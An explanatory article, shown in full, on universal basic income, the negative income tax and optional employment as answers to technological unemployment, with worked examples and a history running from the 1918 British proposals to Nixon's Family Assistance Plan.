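# Optional employment and universal basic income as responses to long-run technological unemployment

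## What do "optional employment" and "universal basic income" mean?

Most households live on wages. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026) shows that the average US household in every fifth of the income distribution gets most of its income, before means-tested benefits and federal taxes, from pay for work. Income from capital, such as dividends and gains on shares, matters most at the very top. If machines did most of the work that employers now pay people for, output could keep growing while most households lost their main source of income.

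Employment is optional when people can live decently without a job and take one only if they wish. Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test and no work requirement. UBI is one policy that could make employment optional, though writers often treat the two as the same idea. A UBI too small to live on would not make employment optional, and a country could make it optional in other ways.

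### Temporary and permanent loss of work

Technological unemployment is the loss of paid work that occurs when machines replace labour faster than new uses for it appear. The economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the phrase in 1930. It can cover two different situations.

A supermarket that installs self-service tills needs fewer cashiers. Its costs fall, shoppers have more money to spend elsewhere, and the firms they spend it with hire. Some of the cashiers find new jobs within months, others take years and a few never do, but employers still want human labour at wages people can live on. Unemployment insurance and retraining suit this kind of displacement because both help people move from one job to the next.

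The loss is permanent if machines also take the new work and do it for less than a person needs to live on. The unemployment rate could be a poor guide to this change, because people might still find jobs, but at wages that fall towards the cost of the machines that could replace them. The extreme case is transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically essential task without human workers. Writing for the Brookings Institution, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) argue that if wages fell significantly, societies would have to distribute income by some means other than the labour market. The two candidates are public benefits and widespread ownership of capital.

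Economists watch for such a shift in the labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work. The rest goes to owners of capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that the labour share in American businesses outside farming was 53.0 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Worldwide, output per hour rose by 58 percent between 2004 and 2024, while labour income rose by 53 percent, according to International Labour Organization figures in UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024).

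Pay can rise even when workers' share of output falls. In the year to that quarter, American hourly compensation rose 1.0 percent after inflation, output per hour rose 2.1 percent, and total hours worked rose 0.2 percent. Workers received a smaller share of a larger total, which is far from a permanent collapse in demand for their labor.

### Universal basic income and its neighbours

The standard definition of a UBI comes from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international association of researchers and supporters. BIEN's *About basic income* lists five features, and each of them excludes something:

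- **Periodic.** The money arrives at regular intervals, so a single lump sum at the age of 18 does not count.
- **Cash.** Recipients decide what to buy. Much existing American support fails this test: public health insurance for people on low incomes was worth 48 percent of the poorest fifth's income before transfers and taxes in 2022.
- **Individual.** Two people who share a home each receive their own payment.
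- **Universal.** Everyone receives it, including the rich.
- **Unconditional.** Nobody has to pass a means test, hold a job or show willingness to take one.

BIEN sets no amount, so ten dollars a month for everybody would qualify. Widerquist (2024), in *The Debate Over the Definition of Basic Income*, adds that the payment must last for a substantial time. He reports that supporters still disagree about whether a payment that shrinks as income rises counts as a basic income, and whether the term should be reserved for payments large enough to live on.

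Several other policies answer the same worry about wages, and the table sets them side by side.

| Policy | What people get | Do they have to work for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income (UBI) | The same regular cash payment for every individual | No |
| Guaranteed income | A regular payment to a selected group, usually people on low incomes | No |
| Negative income tax (NIT) | A payment that is highest for people with no income and shrinks by a fixed share of each unit earned | No |
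| Universal basic capital (UBC) | A share in the ownership of capital, and so in its returns | No |
| Working-time reduction | Shorter normal hours, to share work or to enjoy more free time | Yes |
| Job guarantee | A public offer of a paid job to anyone who wants one and cannot find one | Yes |

Actual usage is less consistent than this. American campaigners increasingly say "guaranteed income" for payments restricted by income, and the Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income?* defines the term as a payment targeted at specific residents. In Canada, as Widerquist notes, income-tested schemes have come to dominate discussion of "basic income" itself. In Ontario's basic income pilot, for example, a single person received up to 16,989 Canadian dollars a year, less half of anything earned, so the payment reached zero at earnings of about 34,000, according to an explainer on the London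 School of Economics blog. A couple received up to 24,027, well short of two single payments. Although called a basic income, the pilot was an NIT assessed by household.

Universal basic capital differs from a UBI in where the money comes from. A UBI paid from taxes depends on a legislature continuing to vote for it, while an owner of shares has a legal claim to the returns but bears the risk that they fall. The distinction is less clear when a public fund owns the shares and pays everyone the same dividend. Korinek counts both as ways of providing a basic income.

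Newer labels from the technology industry are looser. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* describes Musk's version, in which robots make goods so cheap that everyone can afford a good life. It also mentions "Universal Basic Compute", an idea from OpenAI's Sam Altman for giving people a share of computing power. That share is not cash, so it falls outside BIEN's definition unless the holder can sell it.

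### How a UBI and an NIT can come to the same thing

If tax rates are set to match, each person ends up with the same amount of money whether payments go to everyone or only to people on low incomes.

Suppose a government pays everyone 12,000 a year and taxes all earnings at 40 percent. A person who earns 30,000 pays 12,000 in tax and receives 12,000 back, so 30,000 is the break-even point. Now suppose the government runs a negative income tax (NIT) instead. It pays 12,000 to people with no earnings and reduces the payment by 0.4 for each unit earned, so the payment reaches zero at 30,000. It taxes only the earnings above 30,000, again at 40 percent. In both systems a person who earns *y* ends up with 12,000 + 0.6*y*.

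Four people with average earnings of 30,000 make the comparison concrete:

| Earnings | UBI: payment | UBI: tax | NIT: payment | NIT: tax | Final income under either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 | 0 | 12,000 |
| 15,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 21,000 |
| 30,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 0 | 0 | 30,000 |
| 75,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 18,000 | 57,000 |
| **Total** | **48,000** | **48,000** | **18,000** | **18,000** | **120,000** |

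*How to Increase Taxes on the Rich (If You Must)* (Mankiw, 2019) reports that the economist Gregory Mankiw asked a group of Harvard undergraduates to choose between a similar pair of plans, which gave everyone the same net amount and the same reward for earning more. More than 90 percent preferred the means-tested plan, mostly because they saw no reason to send money to billionaires, although a billionaire's extra tax under the other plan would cancel the payment.

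The two schemes do differ in the bottom row of the table, where the UBI moves 48,000 through the public budget and the NIT moves 18,000. Chang, Han and Kim (2024), in *Negative income tax and universal basic income in the eyes of Aiyagari*, prove that a UBI always moves more than the matching NIT when one flat rate applies to all incomes. If the tax rate is *t* and average income is *m*, a balanced-budget UBI pays *t* × *m* to every person. The matching NIT pays *t* × (*m* − *y*), and only to people whose income *y* is below the average, so its total must be smaller. In their model of the American economy, a UBI worth a fifth of average income costs 15.4 percent of GDP and the matching NIT costs 3.8 percent. Harvey, in *Relative Cost of a Universal Basic Income and a Negative Income Tax*, estimated that ending official poverty in the United States in 2002 would have raised government spending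 by $1.69 trillion with a UBI and by $826 billion with an NIT.

Analysts disagree about how much that gap matters. *Universal Basic Income Is Just a Negative Income Tax*, from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, treats it as a serious drawback of the UBI because a gross cost in the trillions deters policymakers. Widerquist considers gross cost the wrong figure because most of the money returns to the people who paid it. He has the better economic case, since the tax on an extra unit of earnings is the same under both schemes, so the larger budget does not by itself discourage work. Opponents can still quote the larger figure, though, and the actual cost of a national UBI depends on much more than this comparison.

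A UBI and a negative income tax (NIT) also differ in timing. Santens, in *Negative Income Tax (NIT) and Unconditional Basic Income (UBI)*, likens an NIT to giving someone $50, and a UBI to giving them $100 and asking for $50 back from their next paycheck. Someone who suddenly loses a job in March already receives the UBI, whereas an NIT based on last year's tax return will pay too little until the office updates its records. The office could ask for monthly earnings instead, but it would then have to check them. Mankiw thinks universal payments and flat taxes are easier to administer for this sort of reason.

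The equivalence also fails if the withdrawal and tax rates differ. An NIT that withdraws its payment at 50 percent and taxes higher earnings at 20 percent is a different policy from a UBI with a flat tax, and it discourages work most among people on low pay.

### What a payment does to one worker's hours

Economists divide the effect of such policies on work into an income effect and a substitution effect. The income effect is the change in how much people work because they are richer, with the reward for an extra hour unchanged. The substitution effect is the change in how much they work because an extra hour earns them more or less after taxes and lost benefits.

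Ignoring existing taxes, a worker who earns 20 an hour for 1,500 hours a year makes 30,000. Suppose a relative starts sending this worker 12,000 a year unconditionally. The worker could now work 600 fewer hours and have as much to spend as before. Because an extra hour of work still brings in 20, any resulting cut in hours is an income effect.

If the 12,000 comes instead as a UBI with the 40 percent tax, the worker earns 18,000 after tax for the same 1,500 hours, and the payment brings the total back to 30,000. The worker is no richer, but now gives up only 12 by working an hour less, down from 20, so any cut in hours is a substitution effect.

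Other workers face both effects at once. A worker on 10 an hour who keeps the same hours is 6,000 better off and takes home only 6 from an extra hour, so both effects point towards less work. A worker on 50 an hour loses 18,000 overall, which is a reason to work more, but keeps only 30 of each extra 50 earned, which is a reason to work less. Theory alone does not determine which effect is stronger. The substitution effect can also favour work if a UBI replaces an existing benefit. Someone whose present benefit falls by 70 for every 100 earned keeps 30, but would keep 60 under a UBI with a 40 percent tax. Harvey shows that all of this holds if the government pays an equivalent NIT instead.

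These calculations assume a fixed hourly wage, which is reasonable when a few hundred people receive a payment but much less so when a whole country does. General equilibrium effects are the changes in wages, prices, taxes and saving that appear only when a policy covers a whole economy. In Chang and colleagues' model, people with a guaranteed income save less for bad years, so the economy accumulates less capital. A UBI of a fifth of average income reduces hours worked by 10 percent, capital by 22 percent and output by 12 percent in the long run, compared with an economy that has no taxes or transfers. Labour earns 64 percent of income in the model, so its results describe an economy that still depends on workers.

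### When a job becomes optional

Elon Musk has predicted that AI and robots will make work optional within a couple of decades, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Fortune*. If machines could do all the work, production would not require human labour, but employment would still not be optional for people with no other income. They would need a wage as much as ever and have less chance of finding one.

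A job is optional for someone who has enough income to live on without it. In *The Voluntary-Participation Ideal (Janus Debates Preview Part 3)*, Widerquist calls an economy where everyone has such an income a voluntary-participation economy. Employers in it must attract workers with the prospect of luxuries, because nobody needs a job to get food and shelter. According to Widerquist, the richest few percent of Americans already live this way. A benefit with a work test cannot make jobs optional for everyone else, because the test works only if people who fail it are denied the benefit. Similarly, a job guarantee may end involuntary unemployment, but it leaves employment compulsory for anyone who has no other means of support.

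Whether a basic income makes employment optional therefore depends on its size. A full basic income is large enough to live on and a partial one is not, though some writers use "full" for a payment that replaces all other state cash benefits. Most recent American experiments paid partial amounts, and Widerquist notes that few reports on them emphasize this. The amount needed to live on also varies from person to person. A payment that covers a shared house in a cheap town may not cover a flat for one person in an expensive city, or the costs of a disability.

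Suppose that a decent life costs 15,000 a year and a basic income pays 12,000. At 20 an hour, taxed at 40 percent, a worker can close the gap with 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. That is far less than a full working year, and it strengthens the worker's bargaining position with a bad employer, but the worker still has to find a job. If automation drives the wage down to 3 an hour, closing the same gap takes nearly 1,700 hours, close to a full year's work. A partial basic income therefore helps people much more while wages are good than if wages collapse.

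## Who first proposed an income without work, and why?

The first detailed plans for an income without work appeared in Britain in 1918. Their proponents wanted to end destitution, or to free people for work that no employer would pay for, and did not expect machines to take most people's jobs. Worry about machines taking jobs became prominent around 1930, and the writers who shared it mostly proposed shorter working hours. Later accounts often treat these separate arguments as one.

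In the 1790s Thomas Paine and Thomas Spence called for universal payments to compensate people for the private ownership of land, which they thought belonged to everyone. *Scheme for a State Bonus and the early roots of the basic income idea* (Van Trier, 2018) dates the first fully developed modern proposal to 1918, when the argument for such payments no longer rested mainly on land.

### Bertrand Russell's small income for all

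The philosopher Bertrand Russell looked for a compromise between socialism and anarchism in the chapter *Work and Pay* of *Roads to Freedom* (1918). Anarchists would give everyone ordinary goods free and ask for no work in return, while most socialists would make people work for their living. Russell thought the anarchist plan was better for liberty and the socialist plan was better for incentives. He feared that officials in a socialist state would count as work only what they approved of, which would exclude new styles of painting and books critical of the government.

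Under Russell's plan, everyone would receive enough for necessities, whether they worked or not. People willing to do work that the community recognised as useful would receive more, even while idle through no fault of their own. Russell also suggested an intermediate income for those who chose to work half the usual hours, and extra for those in especially disagreeable trades.

Russell thought that enough people would still work because most want more than necessities. A man with an investment income just large enough to keep him from want almost always looks for a paid job so that he can afford luxuries. Once nobody had to take a job to avoid starving, the community would also have a strong interest in making jobs pleasant, and Russell believed that much drudgery would stop being a burden at four hours a day. People already did some work unpaid, for the good opinion of their neighbours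 or the feeling of being effective. He expected few people to refuse to work at all, and he weighed them against the poets and thinkers who would no longer need private means.

This was casual observation, and people with investment incomes were hardly typical of the workforce. Russell was cautious about what he concluded from it. He judged that the pure anarchist plan, with no economic reward for work, might succeed but was too risky to try. He proposed the higher income for workers to address that risk.

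Technology mattered to Russell because it made the plan affordable. He estimated that British labour was already productive enough to provide about £1 a day for each family, and he cited the anarchist Peter Kropotkin on market gardeners who raised several crops a year from the same plot. Russell proposed the income to give people freedom, and did not predict that they would run out of work. He kept a reward for work because he thought society still needed a good deal of it.

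### The Milners' state bonus

Mabel Milner and her husband Dennis, an engineer at the Rowntree company in York, were Quakers who wanted a reform that Parliament could pass at once. In *Scheme for a State Bonus* (Milner and Milner, 1918), they proposed that everyone with an income should contribute 20 percent of it to a common fund, which would pay every man, woman and child the same weekly sum. They set this at 5 shillings in pre-war money, or £13 a year.

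The payments for England and Wales came to £470 million a year. The Milners subtracted £70 million that the state would save on poor relief, old age pensions and similar schemes. The remaining £400 million was about a fifth of pre-war national income, which is why they chose 20 percent. They wanted to fix the percentage permanently so that the bonus would rise with incomes, and so with prices, without new legislation.

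This is a basic income with a flat tax, like the worked example in the previous section. A family of five would receive £65 a year, so it gained cash if its income was below £325:

| Family's yearly income | Contribution at 20 percent | Bonus for five people | Cash gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| £160 | £32 | £65 | +£33 |
| £325 | £65 | £65 | 0 |
| £500 | £100 | £65 | −£35 |
| £1,000 | £200 | £65 | −£135 |

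The Milners counted the family on £500 as gaining £10 rather than losing £35, because they valued the security of the bonus at £45 a year, the price of comparable life, sickness and accident insurance. On this basis they claimed that about 90 percent of people would be better off. The £45 is a real benefit only to families who would otherwise have bought such insurance or who valued it at its price. The claim that most people would gain does not depend on the £45, because by the Milners' figures 87 percent of the population lived on less than the equivalent of £160 for a family of five and would have gained in cash.

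The pamphlet gives four reasons for the scheme. Children suffer for their parents' low earnings. Employers pay the same wage to a single man and a father of five. Relief goes to people who have saved nothing but not to those who have saved a little. Finally, people close to destitution have to accept dangerous or badly paid work. The scheme was also meant to calm the strikes and unrest of the last year of the war.

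They expected readers to object that the bonus would encourage "slacking". They replied that people who did no work could already get poor relief or charity, and that hunger only made workers inefficient. Workers would also have their earnings on top of the bonus. They deliberately kept the bonus low because some people are lazy, and noted that if many stopped working, the fund would shrink and so would the bonus.

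The Milners wanted more people at work, and their case for the bonus did not involve machines. Every extra worker would add to the fund, so they hoped the bonus would reduce ill feeling towards women who stayed in industry when the soldiers came home. Dennis Milner called his 1920 book on the subject *Higher Production by a Bonus on National Output*.

The couple founded the State Bonus League in August 1918 with Bertram Pickard, another Quaker. According to Van Trier, it soon had 22 branches, but Dennis Milner won only 5.1 percent of the vote when he stood for Parliament that year. In 1921 the Labour Party's executive rejected the scheme. It objected that the plan raised money without regard to ability to pay and distributed it without regard to need, and it preferred the pensions and unemployment insurance already in the party's programme. Van Trier finds it surprising that the executive's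 many criticisms did not mention paying people who do not work, which has since become the most familiar objection. The League disappeared soon afterwards.

### C. H. Douglas and the missing purchasing power

Some of the League's supporters probably moved on to social credit, a movement based on the ideas of the engineer Major C. H. Douglas. He held that an ordinary commercial economy can never pay people enough to buy what it produces. In *Credit-Power and Democracy*, Douglas (1920) divided a firm's costs into two groups. Group A is payments to individuals (wages, salaries and dividends), and Group B is payments to other organisations, for things such as raw materials and bank charges. The firm must charge at least A + B for its goods, but the public receives only A. Douglas concluded that some goods must go unsold unless extra money comes from another source.

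Suppose a bakery pays 60 to its staff and owners and 40 to a flour mill. Its bread has to sell for 100, but the people it pays directly have only 60. The standard refutation is that the other 40 becomes income too. The mill pays part of it to its own staff and owners and part to a farmer, who does the same, and so on along the chain. The payments that all these firms make to their staff and owners, their A payments, add up to 100.

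Pullen and Smith (1994) point out in *Major Douglas and the Banks* that by the time the bread reaches the shops, the mill is paying people for the flour that will go into later loaves, and they can buy today's bread. Douglas's defenders could otherwise reply that the miller's staff will already have spent their wages. Keynes's one concession was that a firm takes purchasing power out of circulation when it sets money aside to replace its machines and does not yet spend it, although new investment or consumption elsewhere may make up the difference.

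Total demand can fall short of what an economy can produce, but Douglas's accounting does not show that it always must. A temporary shortfall calls for extra spending in a slump, whereas Douglas needed a permanent gap to justify permanent payments. Keynes dismissed much of the theorem as "mere mystification" but credited Douglas with at least noticing the problem of demand, which many orthodox economists had missed.

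Douglas thought that exports and bank loans filled the gap for a time but left industry in debt to the banks. Under social credit, consumers would instead receive new purchasing power directly. In later books Douglas wrote less about A + B and more about a supposed international conspiracy of bankers, which he described in openly antisemitic terms.

Weak demand was therefore the main reason for social credit's payments to consumers. Labour-saving machinery was a supporting argument that became more prominent during the 1920s. An article in *The Nineteenth Century* (1929), for example, urged Britain to learn the "technique of financing consumption" as such machinery spread, and said the world was already trying out a "leisure age" in America.

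### Keynes's forecast for 2030

Keynes gave the argument about machines its best-known form in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), where he told readers that the slump was distracting them from a much longer process. He wrote that living standards in the civilised world had at most doubled in the nearly four thousand years before 1700. Then capital began to accumulate and inventions multiplied, and the average standard of living in Europe and the United States rose about fourfold even though the population grew enormously.

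Keynes expected this growth to keep compounding. Capital that grows by 2 percent a year increases more than sevenfold in a century, so he predicted that by 2030 the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high as in 1930. This forecast was fairly modest, since it required growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year.

In the meantime, rapid change was causing technological unemployment. Keynes defined this as unemployment that arises when ways to save labour are found faster than new uses for it. His definition did not imply that new uses would ever run out, and he called the problem a "temporary phase of maladjustment".

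Keynes also had a different reason to expect less work in the long run, which was that people would have enough. He distinguished absolute needs, such as food, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only because they want to be superior to their neighbours. He conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, but thought that if absolute needs were met, most people would prefer to put their energy into something other than getting richer. He concluded that, barring major wars or a large rise in population, the "economic problem" could be solved, or nearly so, within a hundred years.

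Keynes thought people would still need some work to be contented, so they would share whatever was left as widely as possible, in three-hour shifts and a fifteen-hour week. This work would satisfy a habit as well as produce goods. Working hours have fallen much less than he expected.

Keynes feared a general "nervous breakdown" when people no longer had to strive, as evolution and upbringing had trained them to do. He drew his evidence from the rich. He thought most people with an independent income but no duties or ties had failed to find a good way to live, and that many well-to-do wives were unhappy because wealth had taken away their traditional tasks. These are impressions of a small class, and Keynes was confident that people would use leisure better with practice.

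Keynes expected machines to bring leisure. He thought the number of people free from economic necessity would grow steadily and the customs that govern the distribution of wealth would change, but he did not explain how these people would get their income. Nor did he propose an income without work, although people whose labour nobody wanted to buy would need one however high the average standard of living rose. Others later connected the leisure he expected with a basic income.

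### Shorter hours: Russell's pins and the Senate's bill

Russell returned to the subject two years later, when unemployment was much worse. In *In Praise of Idleness* (1932) he imagined a group of people working eight hours a day to make all the pins the world needs. An invention then lets the same people make twice as many pins. Pins are already so cheap that a lower price would hardly increase sales, so half the labour is unnecessary. In a sensible world, Russell wrote, everyone would work four hours instead of eight. In the actual world they go on working eight hours, there are too many pins, some employers go bankrupt, and half the workers lose their jobs. The total amount of leisure is the same in both cases, but in the second the unemployed have all of it and the rest are still overworked.

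For everything else to go on as before, as Russell supposed, the pin-makers must earn as much for four hours' work as they used to earn for eight. The invention makes this possible by doubling the number of pins made per hour, but only if the workers get the gain. If employers keep it as profit, the workers work half the hours for half the pay. If competition lowers the price of pins instead, customers can spend the savings on other things, and the firms that supply those things may hire the redundant pin-makers. Russell leaves out this possibility, although he opens the same essay by insisting that a man who spends his income gives employment to others. His example works best for an economy in which people have nearly enough of everything.

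Russell's 1918 plan made necessaries free to all, whereas in the essay people earn their necessities and a few basic comforts by working four hours a day. Russell now accepted a limited duty to work, because he thought it unjust to consume more than one produces. Machines are much more central to this argument, as is his dislike of the belief that work is virtuous in itself. But the essay argues for short hours, and his support for a basic income is in the earlier book.

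The United States Senate came close to Russell's remedy the following year. In December 1932 Hugo Black, a Democratic senator from Alabama, introduced a bill to ban interstate and foreign trade in goods made in workplaces where anyone worked more than six hours a day or five days a week. Sagert's *Thirty-Hour Week* reports that the American Federation of Labor drafted the bill, that Black hoped it would create 6 million jobs, and that the Senate passed it 53 to 30 on 6 April 1933.

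The reasoning was that a factory with 100 workers on 40 hours a week would need 133 on 30 hours to get the same total hours. But the bill set no minimum wage, so unless hourly pay rose, each of the original workers would lose a quarter of their income. Kidd notes in *Black Thirty-Hour Bill* that critics said work-sharing spread misery instead of relieving it.

President Franklin Roosevelt thought the limit too rigid and doubted that it would bring recovery. His labour secretary, Frances Perkins, who pointed out that dairy cows could not be kept to a six-hour day, drew up a substitute with minimum wages as well as maximum hours. Business groups disliked that too, and lobbied to let industries draw up their own agreements. The administration settled on a broader law, the National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933, which regulated hours as one part of a general recovery programme. Black eventually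 stopped pressing his own bill because he accepted that the new law's industry codes would deal with long hours.

The bill remained in House committees for five years. Supporters tried to revive it in August 1935, but the Senate voted 61 to 23 against substituting it for another measure, according to the congressional voting database Voteview (1935). When Congress passed the Fair Labor Standards Act in 1938, it left out the thirty-hour week.

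The bill's supporters did talk about jobs lost to machines. Some economists in the 1920s had recommended shorter hours as an answer to the problem, and in 1932 the Technocracy movement attracted attention with dramatic claims about it. But Kidd concludes that most people saw the shorter week as a temporary measure against the Depression. President Herbert Hoover had already been urging companies to share out work voluntarily, and Black presented his bill as a way to spread purchasing power and an alternative to public relief. The bill offered people paid work, but no income if they were without it.

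### Cole and Meade's social dividend

The Milners' idea survived mainly through G. D. H. Cole, an Oxford political theorist close to the Labour Party. Van Trier found Cole's name on a list of people who had agreed to the State Bonus League's principles. Cole described the scheme in a 1920 book and again in 1929, as one of the models for what he later called a social dividend, an equal cash sum paid to everyone as a right.

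The Milners had presented their bonus as insurance, which takes money from everyone in good times and returns it in bad ones. Cole saw it as redistribution and favoured it for that reason. He argued that each citizen should have a share in the product of industry as part of a common heritage. By 1943 he was considering paying for it with either newly created money or general taxation, and he thought it would be hard to fund an adequate dividend through taxation under capitalism. Neither his argument from common heritage nor his case for redistribution depends on machines replacing workers.

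James Meade, later a Nobel laureate in economics, belonged to a group of young scholars and politicians whom Cole assigned to write policy papers for imaginary ministries. In 1935 Meade wrote an outline of economic policy for Labour that included a social dividend as an eventual aim. Despite the mass unemployment of the time, he proposed the dividend as part of a Labour programme for distributing income, not as a response to the disappearance of work. He returned to the idea for the rest of his life and encouraged the economist Tony Atkinson to take it seriously.

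During the Second World War, Cole linked the dividend to William Beveridge's plan for social insurance. He asked in 1944 why it was utopian to give everyone some money if the state was going to provide everyone with health care and schooling. The Family Allowances Act of 1945 gave families a weekly payment, without a means test, for each child after the first. Cole later described these allowances as a first instalment of the social dividend.

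## How did the idea fare from the 1960s to 2020?

The fear that machines would make most workers unnecessary returned in the United States in the early 1960s, when computers were spreading through industry and unemployment stayed above 5 percent. Keynes and Russell had proposed shorter working hours in response to the same prospect, but some American writers now called for a guaranteed income instead.

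### Theobald and the Triple Revolution

Robert Theobald, an economist and futurist, supplied much of the reasoning for the idea. *This Week in 'Nation' History* recalls that *The Nation* devoted a whole issue to his essay on abundance in May 1963. Theobald forecast that unemployment would rise and wrote that "no conceivable rate of economic growth will avoid this result."

In *Cybernation and Human Rights*, Theobald (1964) distinguished automation from what he called cybernation. An automated line could turn a block of metal into an engine block without human help, but it was inflexible. Cybernation linked such machinery to a computer that made decisions, so a few people could run a system that did many things. Theobald expected these systems to take over all repetitive mental and physical work. He cited estimates that conventional work might need only 10 percent of the labour force, or even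 2 percent. He therefore wanted a constitutional right to an income that no agency or court could suspend.

In March 1964 Theobald and a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the writer Michael Harrington sent a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson. They called themselves the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), after revolutions in cybernation, weapons and human rights, but wrote mostly about cybernation. They argued that people in an industrial economy get the right to consume through their jobs. Workers displaced by machines fall back on meagre benefits and buy little, so firms produce less and other workers lose their jobs too. The committee concluded that "the traditional link between jobs and incomes is being broken" and asked for an unqualified commitment to give every individual and family an adequate income as a right.

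As evidence, "The Triple Revolution" pointed out that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year since 1960, while unemployment stayed at 5.5 percent or more. It estimated that over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count, because many had given up looking. It also estimated that private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957 to 1962 through its own efforts. But firms also hire too few people when total spending is too low, and these figures don't show whether that or automation was the cause.

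The signers disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Most wanted public works, new housing and more teachers, all of which would create jobs. Theobald and the car worker James Boggs dissented in a footnote because they expected machines to take the new jobs as well. A White House aide replied that the president was already fighting poverty and had asked Congress for a commission on technological change.

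### The commission's answer

Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress that August. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell and the union leader Walter Reuther. *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission's report, rejected the "extreme view" that a glut of productivity was about to make paid employment obsolete. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by about 3.2 percent a year since 1947, compared with 2 percent in the 35 years before the end of the war. The commission accepted that technical change had sped up but found no sharp break with the past.

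The commission reasoned that unemployment falls only if output grows faster than the sum of growth in the labour force and in output per hour, minus any fall in the hours each person works. From 1953 to 1960 output grew by 2.4 percent a year, and another 0.4 percentage points would have stopped unemployment from rising. After 1960 output grew by more than 4.5 percent a year, helped by tax cuts in 1964, and unemployment fell from 5.6 to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965. The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work." Because unemployment had fallen without machines becoming less capable, it blamed weak demand for the general level of unemployment, though it agreed that technology helped to determine which workers and places suffered.

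Theobald had already dismissed the first signs of this recovery, arguing that unemployment was falling mainly because discouraged people had left the labour force. If so, the share of adults working or looking for work should have kept shrinking. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it rose from 58.7 percent in 1964 to 60.1 percent in 1969, mainly because more women took jobs, and unemployment fell to 3.5 percent. The Vietnam War accounted for some of the extra demand, and "The Triple Revolution" had warned that military spending was propping up employment. But the number of Americans with jobs was about a quarter higher in 1979, after the war, than in 1969.

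The commission nevertheless recommended public jobs for the long-term unemployed and asked Congress to study a "minimum income allowance" or negative income tax (NIT). About half of the 35 million Americans in poverty lived in families whose breadwinner already worked full time, so full employment alone would not end their poverty. Opponents tended to overlook the difference between this argument and Theobald's. For example, the free-market foundation FEE published an article in 1966 saying that the commission had recommended guaranteed incomes for all.

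The economist Wassily Leontief thought the commission had avoided the real issue, the harder question of how national income would be divided between workers and owners of capital. Writing in The New York Review of Books in December 1966, he compared workers with horses. The number of horses in the United States grew until 1910, when there were about 20 million, and they had been eating better and working shorter hours. Then cars, trucks and tractors took over their work. The economy went on growing, and a horse that owned shares would have prospered, but no amount of government spending could have saved the horses' jobs, because machines did the same work better and more cheaply.

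The fall in unemployment refuted Theobald's forecast that growth could not bring unemployment down, and the automation debate lost its urgency. It did not refute Leontief, because it showed only that employers still wanted human labour in the 1960s. Congress had also asked the commission to look only ten years ahead.

### Friedman's case for a negative income tax

The economist Milton Friedman proposed a negative income tax (NIT) in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) for reasons that did not depend on forecasts about automation. He had developed the idea in the early 1940s, according to Zamora Vargas in *Welfare without the Welfare State*.

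Moffitt (2003), in *The Negative Income Tax and the Evolution of U.S. Welfare Policy*, describes Friedman's case for a negative income tax. Most welfare programmes of the time reduced benefits by a dollar for every dollar earned, so recipients gained nothing from a low-paid job. A negative income tax would let them keep part of what they earned. It would help people because they were poor, rather than because they were old or farmers. It would pay cash and, unlike a minimum wage, would not interfere with prices. Friedman also hoped it would replace the existing "rag bag" of programmes and cost less to run.

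Theobald's scheme looked similar on paper. Peel (1967), in *The Negative Income Tax and Other Welfare Proposals*, a paper for the Library of Congress, gives figures for both that allow a comparison for a couple with two children:

| Family's own income | Final income under Friedman's plan | Final income under Theobald's plan |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,500 | $3,400 |
| $2,000 | $2,500 | $3,600 |

Earning $2,000 raised a family's total income by $1,000 under Friedman's plan and by $200 under Theobald's. Theobald saw little value in a strong incentive to work because he expected machines to leave few jobs. If he was wrong, his plan removed most of the financial reason to accept low-paid work. But Friedman's plan left families without jobs on less than half the official poverty line, and there would be many such families if Theobald was right.

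### Nixon's Family Assistance Plan

Support for some kind of income guarantee was broad by 1968, when more than 1,200 economists signed a letter asking Congress for one. Guerra-Pujol (2020) notes in *Guaranteed Income* that Friedman did not sign, probably because the letter seemed to add a guarantee to existing programmes instead of replacing them.

In August 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed the Family Assistance Plan, an NIT for families with children. A family of four with no other income would receive $1,600 a year. It could earn $720 without losing any of the payment and would then lose 50 cents of it for each additional dollar earned, so the payment ended at earnings of $3,920. The plan covered parents who already had jobs and had a work requirement with many exemptions. Nixon insisted it was not a guaranteed income.

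Unemployment was 3.5 percent that month, and White House officials argued about welfare and votes rather than automation. Michelmore traces the dispute in *"The New American Majority" and the Changing Politics of Welfare*. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a presidential adviser, and his allies persuaded Nixon that the plan would win over white workers in the North and voters in the South, who stood to gain most. The economist Arthur Burns warned that putting millions more people on welfare would anger those same workers.

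Wilbur Mills, the Democrat who chaired the House Ways and Means Committee, got the bill through his committee by 21 votes to 3. The full House passed it by 243 to 155 on 16 April 1970, according to Voteview.

The Senate Finance Committee, under Russell Long of Louisiana, was much less friendly to the bill. After three days of hearings, it gave the administration a chance to reconsider it. The committee's staff paper, *H.R. 16311, The Family Assistance Act of 1970* (1970), said the bill had "many defects". Senator John Williams, a Delaware Republican, showed that some families would be worse off if they earned more, because they would also lose food stamps, public housing or medical benefits. Friedman had made a related objection. As Moffitt explains, a family that receives several benefits loses part of each when its earnings rise, and the losses can add up to almost everything it earns.

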